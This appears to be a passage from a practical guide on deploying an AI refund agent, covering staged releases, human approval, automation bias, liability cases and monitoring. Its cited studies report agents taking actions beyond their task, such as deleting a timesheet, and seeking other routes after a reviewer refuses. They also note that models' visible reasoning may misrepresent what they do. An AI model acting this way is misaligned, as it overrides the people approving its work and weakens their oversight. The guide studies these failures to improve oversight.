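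A model's safety results need the same caution. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* observes that much current testing examines the safety of the underlying model rather than the reliability of the finished application. Results from conversation also may not carry over to an agent with tools. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a joint exercise on agent tasks in which one model's safety pass rate was about 57% in its best language and another's was about 35%. An earlier exercise with conversational tasks had reached about 99%. The drop is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure the effect of moving to agent tasks, because the models, topics and amounts of data also differed. English did slightly better overall, but in some breakdowns it did the same as other languages or worse, so the shop can't assume that its second-language customers will always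 get worse results.

### How practitioners test

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the best available survey, found that 75% of teams did not use formal benchmarks, partly because few suitable ones existed and building their own was hard. These teams relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, in which some users get one version of a system and some get another. In 74% of cases, people were the main means of evaluation, supported by other methods such as judge models. The study surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams, and its main figures come from the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

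The builders also limited their agents' autonomy, and in 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams kept an old model running alongside a new one because their prompts and tests suited the old model's behaviour and the new one broke the workflow.

Pan and colleagues collected this evidence between April and November 2025, so the agents they studied ran on models that are now several generations old. The ten-step limit in particular may have loosened. Their sample drew disproportionately on their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. The sample also included only agents that had reached users. If failed projects relied on human evaluation just as heavily, the 74% figure shows only that the practice is common, not that it works.

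According to the interviews, builders started with their own staff because mistakes there do less harm and someone who knows the work is usually nearby to notice them. Of the agents in the survey, 52% served employees and 40% served outside customers.

### Releasing in stages

IMDA describes three ways to limit a release. The deployer can start with trained or experienced users, with fewer tools or more secure ones, or with lower-risk systems. GovTech used all three when it introduced its coding assistants.

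After testing for common failures and attacks, GovTech began with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees used the assistants, which could plan and carry out tasks in a developer's own environment but had no external tool servers. GovTech kept them away from critical infrastructure and from systems with extensive access to data.

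Meanwhile, to prepare for the next phase, the agency set up central logging and a way for developers to reach approved tool servers from an isolated environment, then had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case study in May 2026, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies and then to vendors and contractors. The tool servers are released separately, first to GovTech's own developers, starting with the one for the design program Figma, and later to the rest of the government.

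It is good practice to keep these paths separate, because a deployer that adds new users and new tools on the same day will struggle to tell which change caused a problem. GovTech came closer to this problem by giving the assistant more autonomy at about the same time as it reached more people. Developers had found the constant requests for permission tiring, so the agency let them choose isolated environments in which the assistant can run some commands without asking.

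In the first phase, GovTech learned mostly about network settings, tired approvers and awkward infrastructure. A small internal release is a good way to find such problems. Limiting it to trained employees and low-risk systems keeps it safe, but also makes it a poor guide to the next phase, because it shows little about what a contractor might do on a sensitive system. The case study also gives no threshold for moving from one phase to the next, such as a maximum number of errors, so an outsider cannot tell what result would have kept GovTech in the first phase.

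The shop's own stages differ in the number of requests, and its plan can set out what must be true before each increase:

| To enter | What must be true |
|---|---|
| **First release** (100 a day) | On old requests, the agent got at most 5 of 1,049 decisions wrong for second-language customers, and at most 5 of 1,049 for everyone else. The payment tool rejected every test payment that would have taken an order above $100, and it stops at $5,000 a day. No test conversation revealed another customer's details. Staff have practised switching the agent off and taking over its cases. |
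| **Wider release** (500 a day) | The agent met the same error limits on live requests. Every request ended in a decision or reached staff within 48 hours. The shop has repaid every customer whom it found the agent had wrongly refused. |
| **Full release** (2,000 a day) | The limits still held at 500 a day. Engineers planted a fault in a test copy of the system, and the staff on duty noticed it within an hour. Named people could take over the whole workload. The chief operating officer has accepted the $90,000 daily limit. |

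The shop plants a fault because its estimate of a $3,300 loss assumes that someone will find a fault within an hour, which it has not yet tested.

The first release would still be slow to produce live evidence about second-language customers. At ten of their requests a day, it would take 105 days to produce 1,049 decisions. The shop could instead fill half of the first release with requests from this group, which would give it enough decisions from both groups after three weeks. Staff would still be checking the agent's refusals to this group, so the shop would have to measure the error rate on the agent's original proposals.

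### Is a staged release an experiment on customers?

A deployer stages a release because it expects to find failures that its tests could not reveal. Some customers in the first stage will suffer from these unknown problems, while most of the benefit will go to the shop and to later customers. Medical researchers need a patient's consent before they do anything similar, but people who return shoes have not given theirs. The shop's plan also exposes second-language customers to more of the risk, because the agent receives a quarter of their requests but fewer than 3% of everyone else's.

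People usually defend a staged release by pointing out that it exposes fewer people, and the difference is large. If the agent has an undiscovered error rate of 5.5%, three weeks at 100 requests a day produce about 116 wrong decisions, compared with 2,310 at 2,000 a day. This is a reason to prefer a small release to a large one, but not a reason to release the agent now rather than after another month of testing.

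A better defence has to show that more testing would not answer the question. More testing would not reveal abandoned requests, which show up only when real customers deal with the agent. It would mostly answer the question for R2, so the shop should first meet its error limits on old requests. Before any customer depends on the agent, the shop can also have it decide live requests in the background while clerks make the actual decisions. A deployer that skips these steps because using live customers costs less than paying reviewers has no good answer to the objection. The same criticism applies to the A/B tests that Pan and colleagues found if a team uses them to discover faults it could have found without users.

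The comparison with medicine also has limits. A shop can repay a customer it wrongly refused, often in full, whereas a doctor may be unable to reverse a drug's side effects. But repayment helps only if the shop looks for the customers it has wronged, so it must find and repay them as a condition of the wider release. Repayment doesn't undo the leak of a customer's address. The shop can't justify testing for leaks on real customers by using only a few of them, so it has to put the protection in place before the first customer writes in.

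The shop should tell customers that an agent will handle their request and let them choose a person instead. The people who opt out may be the ones the agent would have served worst. If so, results in the first stage will be better than results after full release. The shop should still offer the choice, but expect the agent's error rate to rise when more people use it.

With these conditions in place, the objection is much weaker for refunds of $40. The extra risk to second-language customers is the hardest part to defend, and the defence depends almost entirely on the staff who check the agent's refusals. At the shop's expected refusal rate, they would see about a dozen refusals a day. Nearly all would be correct, and a tired clerk doing such work tends to start approving every one.

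## Human approval and responsibility

The shop relies on a clerk to catch the agent's wrong refusals, and many other organisations depend on people in the same way. They usually call this "human oversight", a term that covers three different jobs:

| | When | What the person must be able to do | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approving** | Before the action | Judge one proposed action and reject it | A clerk approves or rejects a $250 refund |
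| **Intervening** | While the agent works | Notice a problem and stop the agent in time | A supervisor sees refunds rising sharply and cuts off the payment tool |
| **Answering for the outcome** | Afterwards | Explain what happened, repair the harm and get the agent changed | The head of customer service repays wrongly refused customers and has the fault fixed |

A deployer can have someone who approves an agent's decisions, someone who can switch it off, or someone who is accountable for its results, without having the other two. For example, a clerk who approves refusals may have no power to switch the agent off, and a director can be accountable for thousands of payments without having seen any of them.

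### Does human approval make an agent safe?

People who defend a deployment by pointing to human approval usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Every risky action reaches a person before it happens.
2. That person understands what the action would do.
3. The person has time to judge it.
4. The person is free to refuse.
5. So no risky action goes ahead unless somebody has properly judged it acceptable.

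Even a careful reviewer can misjudge a case, so the conclusion is weaker than "safe". It would still be very useful if the premises were true. Most of the evidence about the premises comes from coding agents, which ask for approval far more often than other agents do.

Many risky actions get no human review because users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

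An agent can also cause harm through actions that don't require approval. The refund agent needs approval to pay more than $100 on an order, but not to ask a customer for a third photograph. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps human approval at shortlisting and final selection. But if a recruiter reads only the top of the agent's ranking, nobody reviews a good candidate the agent placed near the bottom.

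Even when a request does arrive, the person reviewing it may not understand what it would allow. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, if the shop clerk's screen reads "Refuse: customer opened the parcel", the refusal looks correct. The clerk could spot the mistake only by reading the customer's own words, "the shoe is opened under".

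Reviewers have little time for each request because requests interrupt their other work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action spent about eight seconds on each, and approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw (40%). Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

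Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the figure is 66 out of 204, or about a third. Another group in the experiment set rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The value of a rule that the agent must ask first therefore depends on how well people answer.

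How freely a reviewer can refuse depends on how much extra work a refusal takes. Suppose the shop expects a clerk to finish 30 cases an hour. Approving the agent's decision takes one click, while overturning it means working out the correct sum and writing a note. The target discourages the clerk from disagreeing, even though nobody has forbidden it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. It also reports that agents try to find another route after a refusal, so a reviewer may have to refuse the same thing more than once.

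*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for either approving or rejecting a high-risk action. This would also make the two choices take about the same effort.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

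Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. IMDA notes that it is a particular danger when the system has been reliable. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. It builds up over the day, whereas automation bias can affect even the first decision.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test of reviewers. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

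Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about five in six testers approved the command early on. Automation bias is one possible reason. The testers may also have misunderstood the command, or cared less because the code was not their own.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding human reviewers to the automated check would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. If people and the check had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116.

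The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This is reasonable, but the company's own experiment gives little reason to expect a careful review from someone who has already clicked through 50 routine requests. Such reviews need to be rare enough that people give them their full attention.

### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of the agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. Response time is how long they take to decide. IMDA recommends tracking both, because a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and a short response time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

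Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The company says this suggests that many users click through by reflex, but most commands are probably safe, and an attentive user would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may pay more attention to plans, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

The refund agent has the same ambiguity. Suppose that at full release it proposes 50 refusals a day to second-language customers and the clerk overturns one, an override rate of 2%. At least three situations would produce this figure:

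| Wrong refusals the agent proposes in a day | Wrong refusals the clerk catches | Override rate | Customers still wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2% | 10 |

In the top row, both the agent and the clerk are doing well. In the bottom row, the agent is as bad as it was before the shop found the language problem, and the clerk has nearly stopped checking. The override rate depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how many of its mistakes the clerk catches, so the shop can't work out either one from the override rate alone.

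Planted test cases measure how often the clerk catches wrong refusals, separately from how often the agent proposes them. The shop takes old requests in which reviewers agreed that the customer was owed a refund, attaches a wrong refusal to each, and slips them into the clerk's queue. The software doesn't act on the clerk's answers to these cases, so they affect no customer. If the clerk catches half of the planted mistakes, one override a day on real requests suggests that the agent proposes about two wrong refusals a day and that the clerk approves one of them.

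If the shop plants one case a day and a clerk catches all 30 in a month, the clerk probably misses fewer than 10% of such mistakes, by the 3/*n* rule. The planted cases have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a clerk who notices an absurd refusal may still miss "opened under". The shop must also check how often the clerk overturns correct refusals, because a clerk who overturned every refusal would catch every planted case.

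Mitchell and colleagues call such planted cases "canaries", and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also caution that measuring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. The shop should tell its clerks that it plants cases, but not which ones. It should also keep the results out of their appraisals, because a clerk who fears being caught may overturn every doubtful refusal.

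Response times can also be misread. A clerk whose average falls from two minutes to 20 seconds may have become careless or may have learned the job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether the clerk spends 20 seconds on simple and complicated cases alike, which is more worrying.

They also recommend having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. Clerks who did this could not simply agree with the agent. Checking the first release's dozen or so daily refusals this way would take roughly 25 minutes a day. The shop can easily spare the time, and this is probably the best single improvement to the clerk's job.

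Over time, people who only check an agent's work may lose the skill to check it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Clerks will already do this during the first release, because they still decide 1,900 requests a day. At full release, the shop would have to arrange it.

### How Tencent sets its approvals

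Every approval request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so a deployer has to choose which actions are worth one. IMDA describes the choices behind CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent developed and its engineers use. These are its default settings:

| Action | Does it need approval? | How long does approval last? |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and lists of files | No | – |
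| Change files | Yes | Until the session ends |
| Run a shell command (a text instruction to the computer) | Yes | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch something over the network | Yes | IMDA gives no period |
| Use an outside tool | Depends on rules that allow, ask or deny. The user must also confirm trust in a newly connected tool server. | Depends on the rules |

Users and organisations can change the default for each project. For example, they might let the agent edit files freely in a prototype but require stricter approvals where it can reach passwords or live systems.

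In CodeBuddy, approval to edit a file expires with the session, but approval of a shell command can be permanent. This seems odd, since a shell command can do more damage. CodeBuddy compensates by checking commands as they run. If a user has approved a command that downloads documentation, and the agent later proposes a similar command that ends by writing a file, CodeBuddy can ask again. This check may not help if the user has permanently approved "python3 setup.py" and somebody then changes the script, because the command still looks the same.

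CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in ordinary language. In IMDA's example, the agent proposes a long database command and explains that it will back up the database, compress the copy and save it under today's date, without modifying the original. Most people would find this explanation much easier to judge than the command, but it omits that the command would overwrite any backup already saved under that date. A reviewer who reads only the explanation is approving the agent's description of the action, which may be incomplete. For actions that are hard to reverse, the reviewer should also see the effects as calculated by ordinary software, such as a list of the files that would change.

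### From approving to interrupting

Some users stop approving actions one at a time and step in only when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured this in Claude Code, at a time when its default settings asked users to approve each action:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
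| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Automatic approval passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a similar interpretation of the data.

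This is plausible, but the averages do not show that the same people do both. Some experienced users might approve everything without looking, while others watch closely and interrupt often. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. And a user who interrupts has noticed something, but possibly too late.

In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Even so, people were less involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

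Deployers may rely on an agent to ask for help when it needs to, and two studies compared how often coding agents ask with how often users interrupt them. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that across all the tasks in its sample, users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than the agent asked (about 3%). Users corrected the agent after it had finished far more often than they interrupted it, and in total they interrupted or pushed back on about half of all prompts.

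Correcting an agent afterwards works well for programmers, who can usually restore the previous version of their code. It works less well for refunds, because the agent has already paid the money or sent the customer away. A supervisor also cannot follow 2,000 conversations a day, so the shop needs automated alerts to tell somebody when to step in.

### Dividing the work inside the deployer

While the shop names an owner for each requirement, the professional services firm PwC Singapore divided responsibility by role. It assigned four roles for an internal system in which three agents draft sections of reports. IMDA describes the roles, and the last column applies them to the shop:

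| Role at PwC | Duties | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Use case owner** | Confirms that the use is appropriate, answers for responsible use and ensures that suitable human oversight is in place | Head of customer service |
| **Technology risk management team** | Helps assess technology, security and compliance risks, and advises on controls and access rights | Security and compliance advisers |
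| **AI Factory** (the development team) | Designs, builds and maintains the system and its guardrails, and manages model changes | Engineers |
| **End users and subject specialists** | Check, correct and approve each draft before anyone relies on it | Refund clerks |

The best feature of this arrangement is that people's duties mostly match their powers. For example, the developers deal with model changes, so users don't have to discover them on their own, and a specialist who dislikes a draft can rewrite it.

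A refund clerk has less power than PwC's specialists. The clerk can overturn a refusal but cannot change the prompt, the error limit or the number of cases in the queue. If the clerk misses a wrong refusal after approving 40 correct ones, the head of customer service should answer for it, because the head designed a job that people predictably do badly. Otherwise the clerk's approval mainly shifts the blame to the person least able to prevent the mistake.

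PwC's risk team advises on controls, but IMDA does not say what happens if the use case owner ignores the advice. The shop's plan is clearer, since any one of the four owners of its requirements can halt the agent.

### Dividing duties with the supplier

The supplier controls much of what the shop's engineers cannot fix. IMDA advises deployers to look for contract terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection. They should also ask suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data. Useful technical features include access keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of its tool calls. If a supplier cannot offer these, the deployer can choose another product, build its own or give the agent less to do.

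The most valuable contract terms for the shop would probably be advance notice of model changes and access to the logs. The shop might also ask the supplier to share the cost of mistakes. If a new model brought back the second-language problem for 30 days, the shop would owe customers about $13,200, and the contract could make the supplier pay part of it. Customers could still expect the shop to repay them, because the contract is only between the two companies.

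### Who answers to the customer?

An early ruling on this question, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian tribunal that hears small claims. The case concerned a chatbot that gave a customer information but took no action through tools. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

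The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

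The tribunal decided the case on negligence. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. A company with good evidence of testing might therefore have had a better defence. Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot.

In May 2026 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result. It ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as medical specialists. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the rest of the website never made this claim. The court still treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, as the law firm Härting explains in *A chatbot gone astray*. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes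 that the court permitted an appeal, and that no similar American case appeared to have been decided by June.

By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against a chatbot's provider in January 2026, according to Liang in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. The chatbot had given the user the wrong address for a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the promise did not bind the provider and that liability depended on fault. However, the provider ran a general-purpose chatbot, while Air Canada and Aesthetify had used theirs to tell customers about their own services. The ruling is therefore not much help to a shop whose agent misstates the shop's returns policy.

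None of these cases involved an agent that had taken an action, but newer rules apply more directly to agents. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, or what caused it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, addresses refund agents specifically in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

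The CMA advises businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. The reviewer should check that the agent's decisions reflect each customer's request and the time limits and sums that apply. If the agent is overlooking part of the returns policy, the business should correct it quickly. The CMA does not expect a person to approve every refund.

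## Monitoring the agent in operation

Monitoring is repeated measurement of the agent and its effects while it handles real cases, so that the deployer can tell whether its requirements still hold. One kind of monitoring is to have an experienced member of staff regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers, as the CMA advises. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. On that definition, monitoring starts with the shop's first 100 requests a day.

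The shop picks the cases for a test, while monitoring covers whatever customers send. IMDA advises deployers to keep testing after release, so timing does not distinguish the two.

Monitoring uses the record that logging produces. If a shop's agent handles 2,000 requests a day and makes five tool calls for each, the log grows by 10,000 calls a day. If neither people nor software check those entries, the shop is logging the agent's activity but not monitoring it.

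An audit, usually done at intervals by someone outside the team, checks whether people did what they were supposed to do. An auditor might ask whether the reviewer checked every day's sample in March, and who dealt with the alarms. The term has no settled meaning, though. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses "audit" for examining a model before deployment, and some practitioners that Rao and colleagues consulted were still asking how monitoring and auditing differ.

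### Six categories of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It divides monitoring into six categories. The last column applies them to the refund agent:

| Category | Question | One measure for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Functionality** | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled decisions that reviewers find wrong |
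| **Operations** | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of calls to the payment tool that fail or time out |
| **Human factors** | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Share of planted wrong refusals that clerks catch |
| **Security** | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Number of attempts to open another customer's order |
| **Compliance** | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Share of conversations that tell the customer an AI agent is replying |
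| **Large-scale impacts** | Does it promote human flourishing? | Change over a year in the number of requests from each group of customers |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. An abandoned request could fall under functionality or human factors, but counting it matters much more than which category the shop chooses.

The categories come from 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers, drafted some categories, and compared them with drafts from three language models. They presented the result at the largest workshop, which had 157 participants. The two smaller ones had 33 people from federal agencies and 26 outside experts. These figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the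 papers into the categories.

This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. It does not measure whether any monitoring method works, and it covers papers only up to June 2025, since when several generations of models have been released. Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion at the workshops than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. This difference is suggestive, and Rao and colleagues think that researchers may have neglected how people and AI systems affect one another.

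The most basic gap they found is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Participants were often unsure what to measure, how large a change should prompt a response, and what to do about an anomaly. In live use, correct answers to check the agent against often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. The shop can get them only by paying reviewers. Customer ratings are a cheap but poor alternative because, as one participant pointed out, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

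### What to log

IMDA advises deployers to decide what they want from monitoring before deciding what to log, and to give priority to risky actions such as payments and database changes. It recommends monitoring several layers, including the conversation with the user, the tool calls and the model's reasoning.

The case of the customer who wrote "the shoe is opened under" shows why one layer of records is too few. The conversation log contains her words and the agent's refusal. The tool log shows that the agent looked up the rule on opened parcels and never asked for a photograph. The model's written reasoning, if the supplier makes it available, may show the misreading. Someone who had only the tool log would see an orderly procedure that ended in a refusal, and would probably notice nothing wrong.

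Staff can look for causes in the written reasoning, but they should check what they find against the other layers. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of what they do.

Logs also tend to be stored in different places. The shop's supplier may hold the conversations while the payment company holds the payments, so both records need the same reference number for anyone to trace a request between them. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure, so the refund agent's log should be kept in a system that the agent cannot change.

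A complete log is itself a risk, because it can contain everything customers have told the agent. Rao and colleagues report that even timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider identify a user. The shop should keep names and addresses out of the log where an order number is enough, and restrict who can read the conversations.

### Matching alerts to responses

Nobody can read 10,000 tool calls a day, so software has to pick out the ones that need attention. An alert can depend on a fixed threshold, on statistical methods that look for unusual behaviour, or on a second agent that watches the first. IMDA recommends deciding in advance what each alert should lead to. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may have to halt the agent until somebody has looked. At the shop:

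| What sets off the alert | What happens automatically | Who looks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a payment that would take an order above $100 | The payment tool rejects it | Head of payments, at a weekly review |
| The agent tries to open another customer's order | Software blocks the call and passes the case to staff | Security adviser, the same day |
| Reviewers find four or more errors in the daily sample | Nothing | Head of customer service, the same day |
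| The agent approves nearly every request in an hour | The payment tool stops | Supervisor on duty, immediately |

The last alert is meant to catch a fault that makes the agent refund everyone. About 83 requests arrive in an hour. If the agent normally approves 80% of them, and the requests are independent, it will approve 80 or more of the 83 by chance only about once in seven years. The shop can therefore let the software stop payments at that point with little risk of a false alarm. The fault would trigger the alert within its first full hour, as the $3,300 loss estimate assumes.

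A second agent could look for problems that a simple count would miss, such as a reply that misstates the returns policy. But many monitoring techniques are new, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. The shop should test a monitoring agent the way it tests clerks, by planting mistakes and counting how many the agent catches.

### How soon does a sample reveal a problem?

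Small increases in the error rate are harder to find, because each wrong decision looks like an ordinary one. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 100 random decisions a day, as R2 sets out. At the permitted 1% error rate, the sample will contain an average of one error a day, and sometimes two or three by chance. The shop therefore raises an alarm only at four or more errors.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* errors in 100 decisions is C(100, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* decisions from 100. At a 1% error rate, the chances of zero, one, two and three errors add up to 98.16%. Four or more errors therefore occur on 1.84% of days, causing a false alarm about every 54 days.

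If the error rate rises to 3%, four or more errors turn up on about 35% of days, so the alarm comes after about 2.8 days on average. By then the agent, making 40 extra wrong decisions a day, has made about 110 of them, worth roughly $4,500 at the average refund.

The shop can change the sample size or the threshold, but each choice has a cost:

| Decisions checked a day | Alarm at | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Average delay at 3% | Extra wrong decisions by then | Reviewing time a day |
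|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 errors | Every 72 days | 5.3 days | 210 | 1 h 40 min |
| 100 | 3 errors | Every 13 days | 1.7 days | 70 | 3 h 20 min |
| **100** | **4 errors** | **Every 54 days** | **2.8 days** | **110** | **3 h 20 min** |
| 100 | 5 errors | Every 291 days | 5.5 days | 220 | 3 h 20 min |
| 200 | 6 errors | Every 62 days | 1.8 days | 70 | 6 h 40 min |

Lowering the threshold from four errors to three would prevent about 40 wrong decisions when something goes wrong. It would also give staff a false alarm every 13 days, and people who have investigated ten false alarms are likely to be less careful with the next alarm. Doubling the sample would detect problems about as fast and give few false alarms, but it would take up most of one person's working day.

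It takes less work to check more decisions only after an alarm. If staff then review another 200 and treat four or more errors among them as confirmation, they dismiss about six in seven false alarms and confirm about 85% of real ones when the error rate is 3%. The shop would act on a false alarm about once a year.

These figures assume that a second reviewer settles each disagreement between the first reviewer and the agent, as in the tests before release. Without the second reviewer, reviewers who get 1% of cases wrong would set off a false alarm about once a week while the agent was at its 1% limit.

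A gradual decline can do more harm than a sudden one. If the error rate rises only to 1.5%, the alarm takes about 16 days on average to go off. By then, at ten extra wrong decisions a day, the agent has made nearly 160, compared with 110 for the much larger rise.

### Why the second-language group needs its own sample

The shop found that the agent was deciding 5.5% of second-language requests wrongly and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall error rate was exactly 1%, so the daily alarm would have gone off every 54 days, as often as if nothing had been wrong.

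The shop could check the roughly ten decisions from this group in the daily sample separately and raise an alarm at two errors, but at a 5.5% error rate the alarm would take more than nine days to trigger.

A separate sample of 50 from the group's 200 daily requests works much better. With the alarm set at three errors, a false alarm would occur about every 72 days at a 1% error rate, and a rise to 5.5% would trigger the alarm after about two days. By then the agent would have made about 17 more wrong decisions than the limit allows, compared with about 85 using the ten requests from the general sample. The extra reviewing takes an hour and forty minutes a day. Each additional group adds more reviewing and more false alarms, so the shop should take separate samples only for the groups in its impact assessment.

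### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the agent's behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier evidence less reliable. For example, an error rate that was 1% in March may be 3% in June. The agent can change when its supplier updates the model or its memory fills with misleading notes. The requests can change too, as when an agent that the shop tested on requests about boots in January gets requests about sandals in summer. The shop may also change its returns policy, so that an answer that used to be right is now wrong.

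Customers may also adapt to the agent. A participant in one of the NIST workshops used the term "interpretive drift" for changes in people's behaviour caused by using an AI system. At the shop, customers might discover that they get a refund faster if they say "damaged" rather than "doesn't fit", and start saying "damaged" in both cases.

The daily sample can show that errors have increased but not why. To find out, the shop can keep a fixed set of old requests with agreed answers and run them every week through a copy of the agent that cannot make payments. If the agent starts getting these wrong, the agent or one of its tools has probably changed. If its answers stay the same while errors on live requests rise, the cause is more likely to be a change in the requests or the policy.

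The shop can detect some drift before anyone knows the right answers by tracking the mix of products, languages and reasons for return, and comparing it with the mix in its tests. Reviewers can use a large difference to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that the agent is doing badly. The agent may handle sandals well, for example, even if the tests included few of them.

### Can monitoring make up for thin evidence before release?

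A manager who is impatient to launch might argue that the shop can test less because it will be watching closely. Spelled out, the case is:

1. If the agent fails, the failure will be visible in something the shop monitors.
2. Somebody will see it before it has done serious harm.
3. That person will act, and the action will work.
4. So the shop can release the agent on weaker evidence than it would otherwise need.

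This is fairly convincing for ordinary refund errors, because the shop would notice a rise to 3% within days and can repay the customers. Repayment is difficult, though, because a sample gives the error rate without identifying most of the people affected. In 2.8 days the agent decides about 5,700 requests, and rechecking all of them at two minutes each would take about 190 hours. The shop can avoid most of that work if it finds the cause and can search the log for similar cases.

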